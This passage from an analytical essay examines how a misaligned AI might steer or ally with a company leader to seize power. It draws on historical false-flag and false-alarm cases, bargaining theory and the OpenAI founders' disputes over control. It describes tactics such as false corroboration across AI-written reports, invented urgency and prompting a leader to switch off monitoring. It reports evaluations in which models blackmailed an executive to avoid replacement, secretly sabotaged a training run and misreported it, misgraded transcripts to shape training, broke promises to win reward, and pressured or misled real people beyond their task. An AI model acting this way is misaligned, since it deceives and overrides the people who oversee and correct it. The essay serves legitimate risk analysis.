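A League of Nations commission investigated and rejected the claim that the army had acted in legitimate self-defence. But by the time its report appeared in October 1932, Japan had set up a puppet state in the region.

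The officers who staged the explosion needed their commander's consent only for the next step. The cabinet's later choices depended much less on whether ministers believed the story. Similarly, an AI might need to convince a leader only once if the first action made it very hard to turn back.

### A mistaken attack: the Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack. The United States bombed North Vietnam in response to this second attack, which had not happened.

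Much of the evidence came from military listening stations in the region and from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA historian Robert Hanyok later examined the intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* and concluded that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging boats damaged on 2 August.

The mistake began when an American listening station intercepted an order to prepare some boats for "military operations", a phrase that could also mean a long voyage. The order didn't name a target, but the station warned of a planned attack on the destroyers. Their commander, Captain John Herrick, didn't know that the warning was only an interpretation.

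The crews had been warned to expect an attack, and they mistook unreliable radar signals for boats and the sound of their own ships turning for torpedoes. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds. To officials in Washington, the ships' reports seemed to confirm the intercept, although the intercept had influenced how the crews interpreted their instruments.

Several people could have corrected the error. Herrick soon reported doubts and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning. Navy pilots overhead had seen no enemy boats. A second listening station had read the original order as about refuelling, but it sent its report at a lower priority, and the report came out two hours after the shooting stopped. The first station had meanwhile learned that two of the torpedo boats, including one it had named in its warning, were about to be towed away for repair.

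President Johnson, who was campaigning for election, approved air strikes within three hours of the supposed battle. About half an hour later, the NSA issued a translation in which the North Vietnamese seemed to report shooting down two planes and losing two ships. Hanyok found that the NSA had probably combined two messages. In the listening station's version, the North Vietnamese had lost two "comrades", which probably referred to casualties from 2 August.

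Late that afternoon, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs listed five reasons to believe in the attack. Two came from this single translation. A third was an admiral's own conclusion that the attack had taken place, and the other two were disputed sightings of lights.

Many senior officials doubted the evidence but kept quiet. Ray Cline, then a deputy director at the CIA, recalled that Johnson "did not like to deal with uncertainties". Cline also remembered officials demanding the intercepts too quickly for anyone to analyse them.

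Hanyok argues that people at the NSA selected evidence to support the Navy's account. He doesn't describe a conspiracy to invent an attack. The NSA's summaries after the event, including a final report in October, left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts. These omissions came too late to cause the air strikes, but they helped the false account survive.

In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), policy director Louis Giles agrees that there was no attack but denies that anyone skewed or withheld the intelligence. He argues that officials received all the intercepts and that even the uncertainty about "comrades" reached the president. McNamara also told the Senate in 1968 that he would have gone ahead without the intercepts, although Hanyok finds that hard to imagine.

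If McNamara was right, the intercepts justified a decision that Johnson would have made anyway. Either way, much of the listed evidence came from one agency's mistake, and Johnson ordered the strike before anyone could search for wreckage. Congress then passed a resolution that gave him broad authority to expand the war.

### When one AI writes every report

In an AI company, the same model might write the security reports, the forecasts about rivals and the summaries of employee complaints. Suppose that in one week it reports that a director's assistant downloaded sensitive files, that a competitor will pull ahead within months, and that several researchers want a new chief executive. Each statement may be true and have an innocent explanation, but together they look like preparations for a takeover.

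The chief executive may count these as three independent warnings. Suppose each warning is three times as likely if there is a plot as if there isn't. If the chief executive starts out 30% sure of a plot, one warning should raise that to 56%, and three independent warnings should raise it to 92%. But if all three repeat one judgement by one model, the correct figure is still 56%.

False corroboration occurs when sources seem to confirm one another but share an origin. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician's AI telling a lie that six other sources appear to support, though all six lead back to the AI. Human staff who consult the same model add to the effect.

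This can happen even if no copies of the model coordinate. A copy writing a forecast might take a mistaken suspicion from the security report as background and interpret a competitor's hiring as part of the same plot. An honest model could make this error, just as honest sailors did in the Gulf of Tonkin. A misaligned model could start the process with one slanted judgement and let other systems and people build on it.

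An AI workforce could also cause an incident and then blame someone else for it, as the officers at Mukden did. For example, an AI agent with access to the company's systems might trigger a security breach that another agent attributes to a rival. Investigators would confirm that the breach happened, but the explanation would be false. If AI also kept the records of who did what, investigators might have little else to check the explanation against.

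Urgency then discourages the leader from investigating. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *W* the harm from acting against an innocent rival, and *D* the extra harm from waiting if the threat is real. If a short delay would settle the question, waiting is better when

*p* × *D* < (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Suppose the chief executive is 50% sure of a plot. Acting immediately would do 10 units of harm if there is no plot, and waiting a day would do 2 if there is one. The expected harm is 5 from acting immediately and 1 from waiting, so waiting is better. But if the adviser convinces the chief executive that a day's delay would do 12 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting rises to 6, and acting immediately looks better. The adviser has then persuaded the chief executive not to look for more evidence of a plot, without providing any itself.

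One warning sign a board member might notice is several reports that reach the same conclusion but all rest on a single observation. Another is a deadline that falls just before anyone could check the facts, especially if nobody can explain what would happen if the company missed it. Neither sign proves deception, because some emergencies are real and some good evidence comes from a single source.

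### Whether outsiders would expose the deception

A chief executive has sources of information besides the company's reports. Competitors release models, which makes it possible to test forecasts about them. If an AI invents a plot, other people could expose it, because employees talk to directors, journalists investigate, and the accused rival has a strong reason to produce evidence of innocence.

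Even one independent informant can greatly reduce the adviser's influence. In the first example, the sensitive search left the chief executive exactly 50% sure of a plot, so even slight contrary evidence would stop them from acting. Suppose an informant who is right 80% of the time then tells them whether there is a plot. If the adviser ran no inquiry, the chief executive would act 38% of the time, based on the informant's warnings alone.

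The adviser's best inquiry can now raise the chance that the chief executive acts only to about 43%. In one case in six, the inquiry leaves them 80% sure of a plot, and they act even if the informant denies it, because the denial lowers their confidence only to 50%. In the other five, it leaves them 20% sure, and they act only if the informant warns of a plot, which happens in 32% of those cases. The adviser therefore adds only about five percentage points to the chance of action, whereas without the informant it could raise that chance from zero to 60%.

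This protection disappears if the informant's message has to go through the adviser to reach the chief executive, because the adviser might summarise it unfairly or leave it out. A suspicious leader might also discount what the informant says. The accused rival would deny a plot whether or not there was one, and a loyal colleague who defends the rival might look like an accomplice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests that a leader who meets someone harmed by the AI's lie may treat that person's account as one argument against many. Competing AI advisers could help, but only if they draw on separate evidence.

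The historical cases partly support the objection. People close to each event had doubts within hours, and investigators eventually rejected both stories. But by then, Japan had taken Manchuria and the United States had gone to war in Vietnam.

An AI would have trouble sustaining an invented crisis for the months it might take to seize a government, because many people would have to keep believing it while the facts changed. It would have a much better chance of using the crisis to prompt a decision that one person can make in an afternoon, such as suspending a board member or switching off the monitoring of AI agents. The chief executive could reverse either decision after learning the truth, but by then the AI might have used the unmonitored time to make itself harder to stop.

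## Whether a leader would accept an AI's offer of power, and whether the AI would keep it

An AI can steer a leader with selective advice without admitting that it wants anything, but to form an alliance it has to offer the leader a bargain openly. Nobody has publicly documented such a bargain at an AI company, so the evidence comes from bargaining theory, history, and what the founders of one AI company wrote to each other about control.

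| | The leader | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brings | Authority over access, monitoring, training and contracts | Labour, planning and secrecy |
| Wants | Control of a company or state, or safety from a rival | More computing power, no retraining, a say in what its successors learn |
| Can check | Whether the plan is moving forward | Whether the access and computing power have arrived |
| Can't check | What the AI will do after the seizure | Whether the leader will report it, or retrain it later |

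The leader mostly has to carry out their side of the deal before the AI does. Switching off a monitor benefits the AI the same day, whereas the AI's main obligation is to leave the leader in charge after the takeover.

### The leader's gamble

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chief executive values their present position at 10, dominance at 100 and failure at −50. Failure includes a coup that succeeds but ends with the AI discarding them. If *p* is their chance of ending up in charge, the offer is worth

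100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50.

That is more than 10 when *p* is above 40%. At 80% the offer is worth 70, and at 20% it is worth −20.

To end up in charge, the leader needs the seizure to succeed and the AI to keep its promise. If the seizure has an 80% chance of success, accepting is worthwhile only if the leader is more than 50% sure the AI will keep its promise. If the chance of success is 40% or less, accepting isn't worthwhile even if the AI is certain to keep its promise. These thresholds also depend on how much the leader values power. A chief executive who valued dominance at only 30 would need *p* to be above 75%, and one who found the idea repellent would refuse at any odds.

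The AI would probably supply the estimate of *p*, because it would have analysed how the board, the regulators and the army might react, and the leader would have few people to ask for a second opinion. A leader who privately thinks the chance is 20% would expect to lose 30 relative to their present position. If they accept the AI's figure of 80% instead, they would expect to gain 60.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why such a figure should carry little weight. In its model, one state is deciding how much to demand from another and can ask how hard the other would resist. The second state does best to give whichever answer leads to the smallest demand, true or not, so the first learns nothing by asking. Similarly, if an AI gains from the leader's acceptance whatever the true odds are, it will quote 80% regardless, and the leader should stick with 20%. The AI does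 have some reason to be honest about the coup's prospects, since a failed coup would probably end with the company retraining it, but that doesn't give it a reason to be honest about what it would do after a success.

Honest parties also have trouble being believed. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted the warning, because Russia would have had reason to give it even if it were bluffing.

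A signal is more convincing if sending it would harm an insincere party too much to be worthwhile, as mobilising troops might. An AI could give the leader a working means of shutting it down. But Fearon also shows why a party might hold back its best evidence. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning less likely. Similarly, if an AI explained its whole plan, the plan would be easier for the leader to check but also easier to expose.

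### The commitment problem

Even if the AI gives honest odds and intends to keep its word, the bargain may not last. A commitment problem arises when one side can't credibly promise to keep a bargain once its power has grown. Fearon uses this idea to help explain why states go to war when both would be better off dividing what they are fighting over. A declining state may attack a rising one because it expects harsher demands later, whatever the rising state promises now. Powell (2006) argues that all three kinds of commitment problem Fearon describes share the same basic mechanism.

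*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies the same idea to humans and AI with a mathematical model. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the bargaining failed. For the weaker side, that can be less than it had before the two met, because the stronger side may be able to take things from it.

In the model, an AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them a share *x* of all resources only if

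*x* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

Here *θ* is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, and *γ* is the fraction that humans could destroy if cooperation broke down. Mohseni's model is about humanity as a whole, but the same rule can illustrate one leader's position.

Suppose an AI promises a leader half of everything. Just after the coup, the AI would lose 40% of its output without the leader, who can sign treaties and command officers. The leader could destroy another 15% by having data centres shut down. The AI is therefore willing to let the leader have up to 55%, so it keeps its promise. A few years later, machines do most of what the officers did. The AI would now lose only 5% of its output without the leader, and the leader could destroy only another 1%. The AI is now willing to let the leader have only 6%, so it would break its promise even if it was sincere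 when it made it.

Six per cent might be plenty for a leader who only wants to be rich. In Mohseni's model, if AI makes resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, people need just 1% of them to be as well off as before. This gives some support to the economist's argument that, even if the AI breaks the bargain, a small share of a huge economy is still large. That argument is much less reassuring to a leader who wanted to rule, because the AI would now decide the size of the share.

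The leader can also break the bargain. A leader who understands that the AI will soon be stronger has good reason to use its help and then retrain it while that is still possible. An AI that anticipates this has a reason to act against the leader first, or never to reveal its aims. Because neither side can rely on the other to keep the bargain, an open alliance is less attractive to both, and covert steering becomes relatively more attractive to the AI.

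### What could make the promise credible

A leader might try to stay necessary to the AI, for example by making chip deliveries depend on their personal approval. They would have to set this up before the seizure, while they still had something to withhold. The arrangement would fail once the AI could bypass the approval, and AI agents would probably be running the systems that enforced it.

The AI might instead keep its promise because it cares somewhat about the leader's welfare. Mohseni's model allows for this but suggests that a little care isn't enough. If the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to humans, the care required approaches perfect alignment as the AI becomes more capable. A leader who could count on the AI being that well aligned wouldn't need to bargain with it.

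Software might also help hold an AI to a deal with a leader. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how AI agents could serve as commitment devices, carrying out actions automatically when agreed conditions are met. It says the same ability could leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high, and could help with extortion. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says smart contracts, which are programs that execute an agreement automatically, are likely to be among the more useful commitment devices in the near term. It also says that users may be able to circumvent commitment devices, and that better cooperation among agents could harm people outside the agreement. A smart contract could release money on a schedule, but it is much harder to see how one could make an AI obey a head of state for thirty years.

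Ordinary contracts depend on courts, and nobody can sue over a broken promise to help overthrow a government. This would be true even if AIs had rights to own property and make contracts, which the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued would allow repeated trade between humans and AIs. Mohseni notes that they set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from humans.

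AI companies replace their models often, and a successor may not honour a promise that an earlier model made to a leader. Mohseni treats AI as a population of variants, in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread at the expense of those that keep fewer, unless somebody reliably penalises the misaligned ones. Developers, monitors and customers can normally do this, but a leader who has just seized power with the AI's help has probably got rid of many of them.

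### Whether AIs would deal with people or with each other

A misaligned AI may be able to choose between working with other AIs and working with people. In July 2025, Kokotajlo reposted a critique of his scenario by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the comments, Finnveden worried that AIs from separate companies might all be misaligned and collude to overthrow humanity and share what they gained. Tom Davidson, one of his co-authors on Forethought's report about coups, asked why the AIs wouldn't make a deal with some human group rather than with each other. A single AI that sided with people could report all the others.

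Finnveden supported offering AIs deals but doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. AIs would probably find ways to communicate with one another, and people seemed unlikely to offer them a large share of all future resources. Once AIs became capable enough, people would also be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others.

Davidson thought humans could make more credible offers than AIs could, because humans can use legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AIs planning a takeover would be breaking the law and lying, which makes their promises to each other less believable. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning. Finnveden replied that AIs wouldn't have to rely on promises if they could arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

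Much depends on how the AI values additional resources. If the first 1% of the world's resources gives it 60% of the benefit of owning everything, a guaranteed 1% is better than a 30% chance of everything. If it values each additional unit equally, the 30% chance is worth thirty times as much as the guaranteed 1%. Davidson's optimism applies mainly to the first kind of AI, and Finnveden had said from the start that he was worried about resource-hungry ones.

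Davidson also saw hope in the fact that only a few people need to agree to reward the AI, but those people could be a chief executive and two friends. They could offer much less than a government could. Finnveden thought that without some government's support, a few individuals would struggle to give an AI legal rights that other people wouldn't reverse, or weapons to protect its share. The deal is also illegal, so a plotter loses the advantage Davidson thought humans had. The plotter can offer quick access to computing power and a promise about what happens once they control the state, but they would also struggle to make that promise credible.

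*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a 2023 essay, is more pessimistic about the prospects of any human partner. It describes a pre-industrial tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and understand each other far better. Each learns what the tribe has offered the other, and they settle at the tribe's expense. The essay predicts that AIs would likewise exclude humans, because they could negotiate faster and in more detail among themselves.

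A commenter objected that AIs partly aligned with humanity would have an obvious shared cause, as the Allies did in the Second World War, while the misaligned ones would cooperate only out of necessity. That difference would help only if some of the AIs were partly aligned. The objection also doesn't apply well inside a single company, where the agents may be copies of one model and have no differences for a leader to exploit.

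### The conquistadors and their allies

Real empires did find local partners. In 2020 Kokotajlo wrote about Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He thought these cases showed that a small force with modest advantages can take over a much larger society, partly through the same "divide and rule" strategy. His overall opinion had not changed by the time of his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, after he had read more of the history.

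The allies had sensible reasons to join Cortés. Tlaxcala was an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and cut off from goods such as salt. It fought Cortés in September 1519, failed to destroy his force, and then joined him against its old enemy. Indigenous soldiers, many of them Tlaxcalan, made up the great majority of the army that took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. The surviving accounts of what the allies wanted need careful reading. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed native people as childlike.

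Later Tlaxcalan accounts listed the terms of their bargain with Cortés as freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control of neighbouring territory. The Tlaxcalans got some of what they wanted. Their enemy fell, and the Spanish Crown let them keep their own indigenous government and granted them a coat of arms and various privileges. But they still had to supply maize as tribute, and they did not get the territory. Smallpox, which arrived with the Europeans, killed one of their main rulers in 1520 and a great many of their people, and no bargain with Cortés could have protected them from it.

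Tlaxcala probably did as well as it did because Spain kept needing its soldiers and, later, its settlers on the northern frontier. It could also appeal directly to the king, who had authority over the conquistadors. Being needed and having a higher authority to appeal to both help solve the commitment problem, but a leader who had seized a state with an AI's help might soon have neither.

Manco Inca's experience is closer to what such a leader should fear. He allied with Pizarro in 1533, after an Inca civil war, and the Spaniards made him emperor, but he had little power. They imprisoned and abused him. He rebelled in 1536, and his large army besieged Cusco for months but failed to take it.

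The comparison fails in several ways. Manco had an army to rebel with, whereas a chief executive who has replaced their staff with AI may have nobody. But a chief executive can inspect, retrain or switch off the AI before agreeing to anything, so they start with much more control over it than any Inca or Tlaxcalan ruler had over the Spaniards. Kokotajlo also chose expeditions that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. The three conquests show that such alliances can happen and can go badly for the local partner, but not how often.

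### Sole control at OpenAI

Leaders of AI companies have argued about whether one person should control the technology, and a lawsuit has made some of the arguments public. In 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating with Elon Musk, then its largest donor, over a new for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails from these negotiations in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit at the time, so it had an incentive to choose emails that helped its case.

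In September 2017, Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He proposed a board that might grow to 16 people and said he would appoint four of them. He added that if everyone else on the board was truly against them, they should probably lose.

A week later, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two co-founders, told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They feared he would keep it as the company made progress, despite his current intentions. They also disagreed with his claim that their greatest power was their ability to leave, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual.

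This argument between people is an example of the commitment problem. One side promises to give up control later, and the other expects that promise to become less reliable as the company becomes more powerful.

Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying, and he left the board in 2018.

At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that he had sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats only at first, and that new shareholders would have diluted his control. He compared this to Tesla, where he once held a majority and now has around 15% (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). OpenAI argued that nothing guaranteed he would give up his majority.

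Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that Elon Musk first suggested taking 90% of OpenAI's equity and always wanted a majority. Altman described Musk as "unwilling to commit in writing" to terms that would deny him long-term control (Arab News, *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*). He also testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

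Former directors testified that the board had removed Altman in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour that included resisting its oversight. He returned five days later, after employees protested. When asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so." In their 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman had also asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and how AGI connected to his political goals.

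The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal.

The emails show that people at the top of an AI company took the possibility of an "AGI dictatorship" seriously, and suspected one another of wanting it or drifting into it. They aren't evidence that anyone planned a coup. It is ordinary and legal for a founder to ask for majority control of a company, and Musk's email describes a board that could outvote him. The emails also show how a good offer can discourage questions. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they hadn't pressed Musk about control because they thought their own equity was good enough. They eventually raised it, and OpenAI says it came close to accepting his terms.

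### Accepting in order to stop a rival

The founders usually described control as a way to keep AI out of someone else's hands. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to the 2017 email to Musk, he, Sutskever and Brockman all feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship.

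A defensive motive can change the bargain drastically. In the earlier example, the chief executive could refuse the AI's offer and keep a position worth 10. Suppose they now believe there is a 50% chance that a rival will seize power, and that this would be as bad for them as a failed coup. Refusing is then worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20,

and accepting is better whenever *p* is above 20%, down from 40%. At 25%, accepting is worth −12.5. The leader would knowingly take a gamble that they expected to lose, because doing nothing looked worse. An AI that can't persuade a leader that the plan will work can therefore try to persuade them that the rival's will, perhaps with an invented threat.

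The fear could also be reasonable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to countries and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one country develops superintelligence. Companies face a similar problem because the head of a leading company can't easily prove that they won't misuse a decisive advantage.

But a chief executive who refuses the AI could still take the evidence to the government, make it public or offer the rival mutual inspections. If that cut the chance of the rival's seizure from 50% to 10%, refusing would be worth 4, and the AI's offer would again need a chance of about 36% to be worth taking. If the chief executive hears about the rival from the same AI that is making the offer, the AI may leave out these alternatives.

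## Whether today's models manipulate leaders or help them seize power

There is no publicly documented case of an AI model steering a real leader of an AI company towards seizing power. The evidence on whether one might do so comes from staged tests, a few real incidents in which models did things nobody had asked for, and companies' assessments of their own models. It bears on three separate questions:

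- whether models can manipulate people
- whether they do it without instructions to
- whether they would help a leader who asked them for help in taking power.

Models can manipulate people to some extent. In the experiments on investments and public policy, models that researchers had given a hidden goal changed many people's minds. But a misaligned AI would have to start manipulating people for its own reasons.

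### The blackmail tests of 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an AI that monitored email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that the company was abandoning that goal, and that an executive would replace the AI that day with a model that had the opposite aims. They also revealed that the executive was having an affair, which gave the AI a way to threaten him, though nobody told it to.

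Most of the models blackmailed Johnson anyway. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and its older GPT-4o in 15%. When Alex's replacement had the same goals, so that Alex faced being replaced but no conflict of goals, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed him in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 almost never did. With neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed him.

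In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 came closer to manufacturing a crisis. It revealed the affair to Johnson's wife in an email disguised as an automatic company alert. Its plan was to keep Johnson too busy with a personal crisis to go ahead with the replacement.

Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had closed off the honest options, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the rest of the board was unreachable. They had also revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. Because the emails put the affair so close to the shutdown plan, a model might have treated the affair as a clue it was supposed to use.

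However, the artificial setting may also have made blackmail less frequent. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

Blackmail is also very different from steering, because a blackmailed executive knows that the AI has turned against him and has strong reason to report it. Still, some models acted on the threat of replacement alone, and a company's leaders are the people who can remove that threat.

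These results are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic says its newer models no longer show the behaviour, which it attributes to online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). But the test is famous, so a newer model might also behave well because it recognises the scenario.

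### Newer models that act against their users

A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for other failures in 14 newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. An AI auditor ran each simulated scenario 20 times per model, and a second AI classified the results.

In one scenario, the model was the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team planned to train away some of a model's capacity for introspection. The agent had objected, but the project lead had said the decision was final. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the training job, the team would notice and restart it. It secretly replaced a file so that the training ran normally but had none of the intended effect. It then reported that the training had succeeded, without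 mentioning the change. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly whether anything was missing from the report.

Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs and interfered openly in another eight. Of the 11 other models in this scenario, only Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, and only once. Many of the others interfered without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 runs.

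Gemini's report is a clear example of selective advice to a manager, and nobody had asked for it. But the model's apparent motive was an objection to the experiment rather than a wish for power. In 12 of its 20 runs, it also mentioned that it might be in a test, so it might behave differently in a real company.

Lynch and colleagues found another kind of slanted report when they asked models to grade transcripts. In each transcript, a Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because the instruction would have helped with mass surveillance. The grader had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, so the correct answer was always no. The researchers varied what they told the grader about how the company would use the answer.

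| Model | Wrong answers when the correct answer would train away such refusals | Wrong answers when the correct answer would protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the difference in answers came from the expected effect on later models. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer in only 11.1% of cases in the first condition, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. A stricter definition of following an instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong answers to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to answer.

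This should worry a chief executive who reads AI-written safety assessments, because the graders misreported a simple fact to influence how the company trained its models. But they did it to keep the models refusing to help with things like mass surveillance. A model with the same values might also resist a leader who was trying to seize power, perhaps by misleading that leader.

### An AI that wants approval

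An AI could also mislead people to get a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's answers. Because the grader normally rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to score well usually behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want. To tell these models apart, the researchers made what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want.

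1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

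A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A version from earlier in training broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. More training had therefore made the model's behavior depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. The model was older and had no safety training, so the rates for released models could be very different.

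An AI that wants approval for its own sake has no particular loyalty to a chief executive. In this experiment, it sided with the grader against the company's leaders. It would probably flatter the chief executive if its score depended on their satisfaction, and it might help with a coup if it expected a good score for helping. But it would have little reason to plan one, since it could get approval just as easily by helping with routine work, such as preparing a budget.

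An AI that wants power would treat the chief executive as a means of getting it. It might accept a low score today, or give unwelcome advice that turned out to be right, if this made the chief executive trust it more. It would care a great deal about who controlled its training and computing power in five years, while an AI that seeks approval might not care at all.

While the company is supervising them, a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to power could be very hard to tell apart. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek approval only to avoid modification or to gain influence later, and their method can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. Once supervision stopped, a model that had sought approval as a means to power would no longer have any reason to please people who couldn't affect it. One that wanted approval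 for its own sake would have no score to pursue, so its behaviour would be hard to predict. It might even try to take control of the scoring.

A leader who switches off monitoring and retraining to carry out a coup would therefore remove the main incentive that had kept either kind of AI obedient. The promise-breaking is also a bad sign for a leader considering an alliance with an AI, because that alliance would depend on the AI keeping its word after it stops being rewarded for doing so.

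### Pressure on real people

The closest real case to a model manipulating a decision-maker happened in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (AISI, 2026). The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the internet. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

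Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs. AISI's researchers later recreated the test in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets weren't real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

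Lynch and colleagues mention another case, which happened outside any test. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

In both cases, a model put pressure on a person who, like a chief executive, had the authority to approve something. The first model was trying to complete a hacking exercise, and the second was trying to get its code accepted. As far as anyone can tell, neither was trying to gain power. These cases are evidence that a model may try to manipulate someone who is keeping it from completing its task, even if nobody suggests this.

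In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports the best-known example. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating it might have information about a case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip mentioned seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained none. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

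Anthropic's instructions had ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. In other cases, Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers or got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

These incidents are weak evidence about steering, because Claude had no apparent interest in the murder investigation and gained nothing from the tip. They are more informative about supervision, because the police didn't learn of the false tip until October. If Anthropic can miss an invented statement on a public website for that long, it might also miss a slanted sentence in a private briefing, which looks much more like ordinary work. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal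 tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

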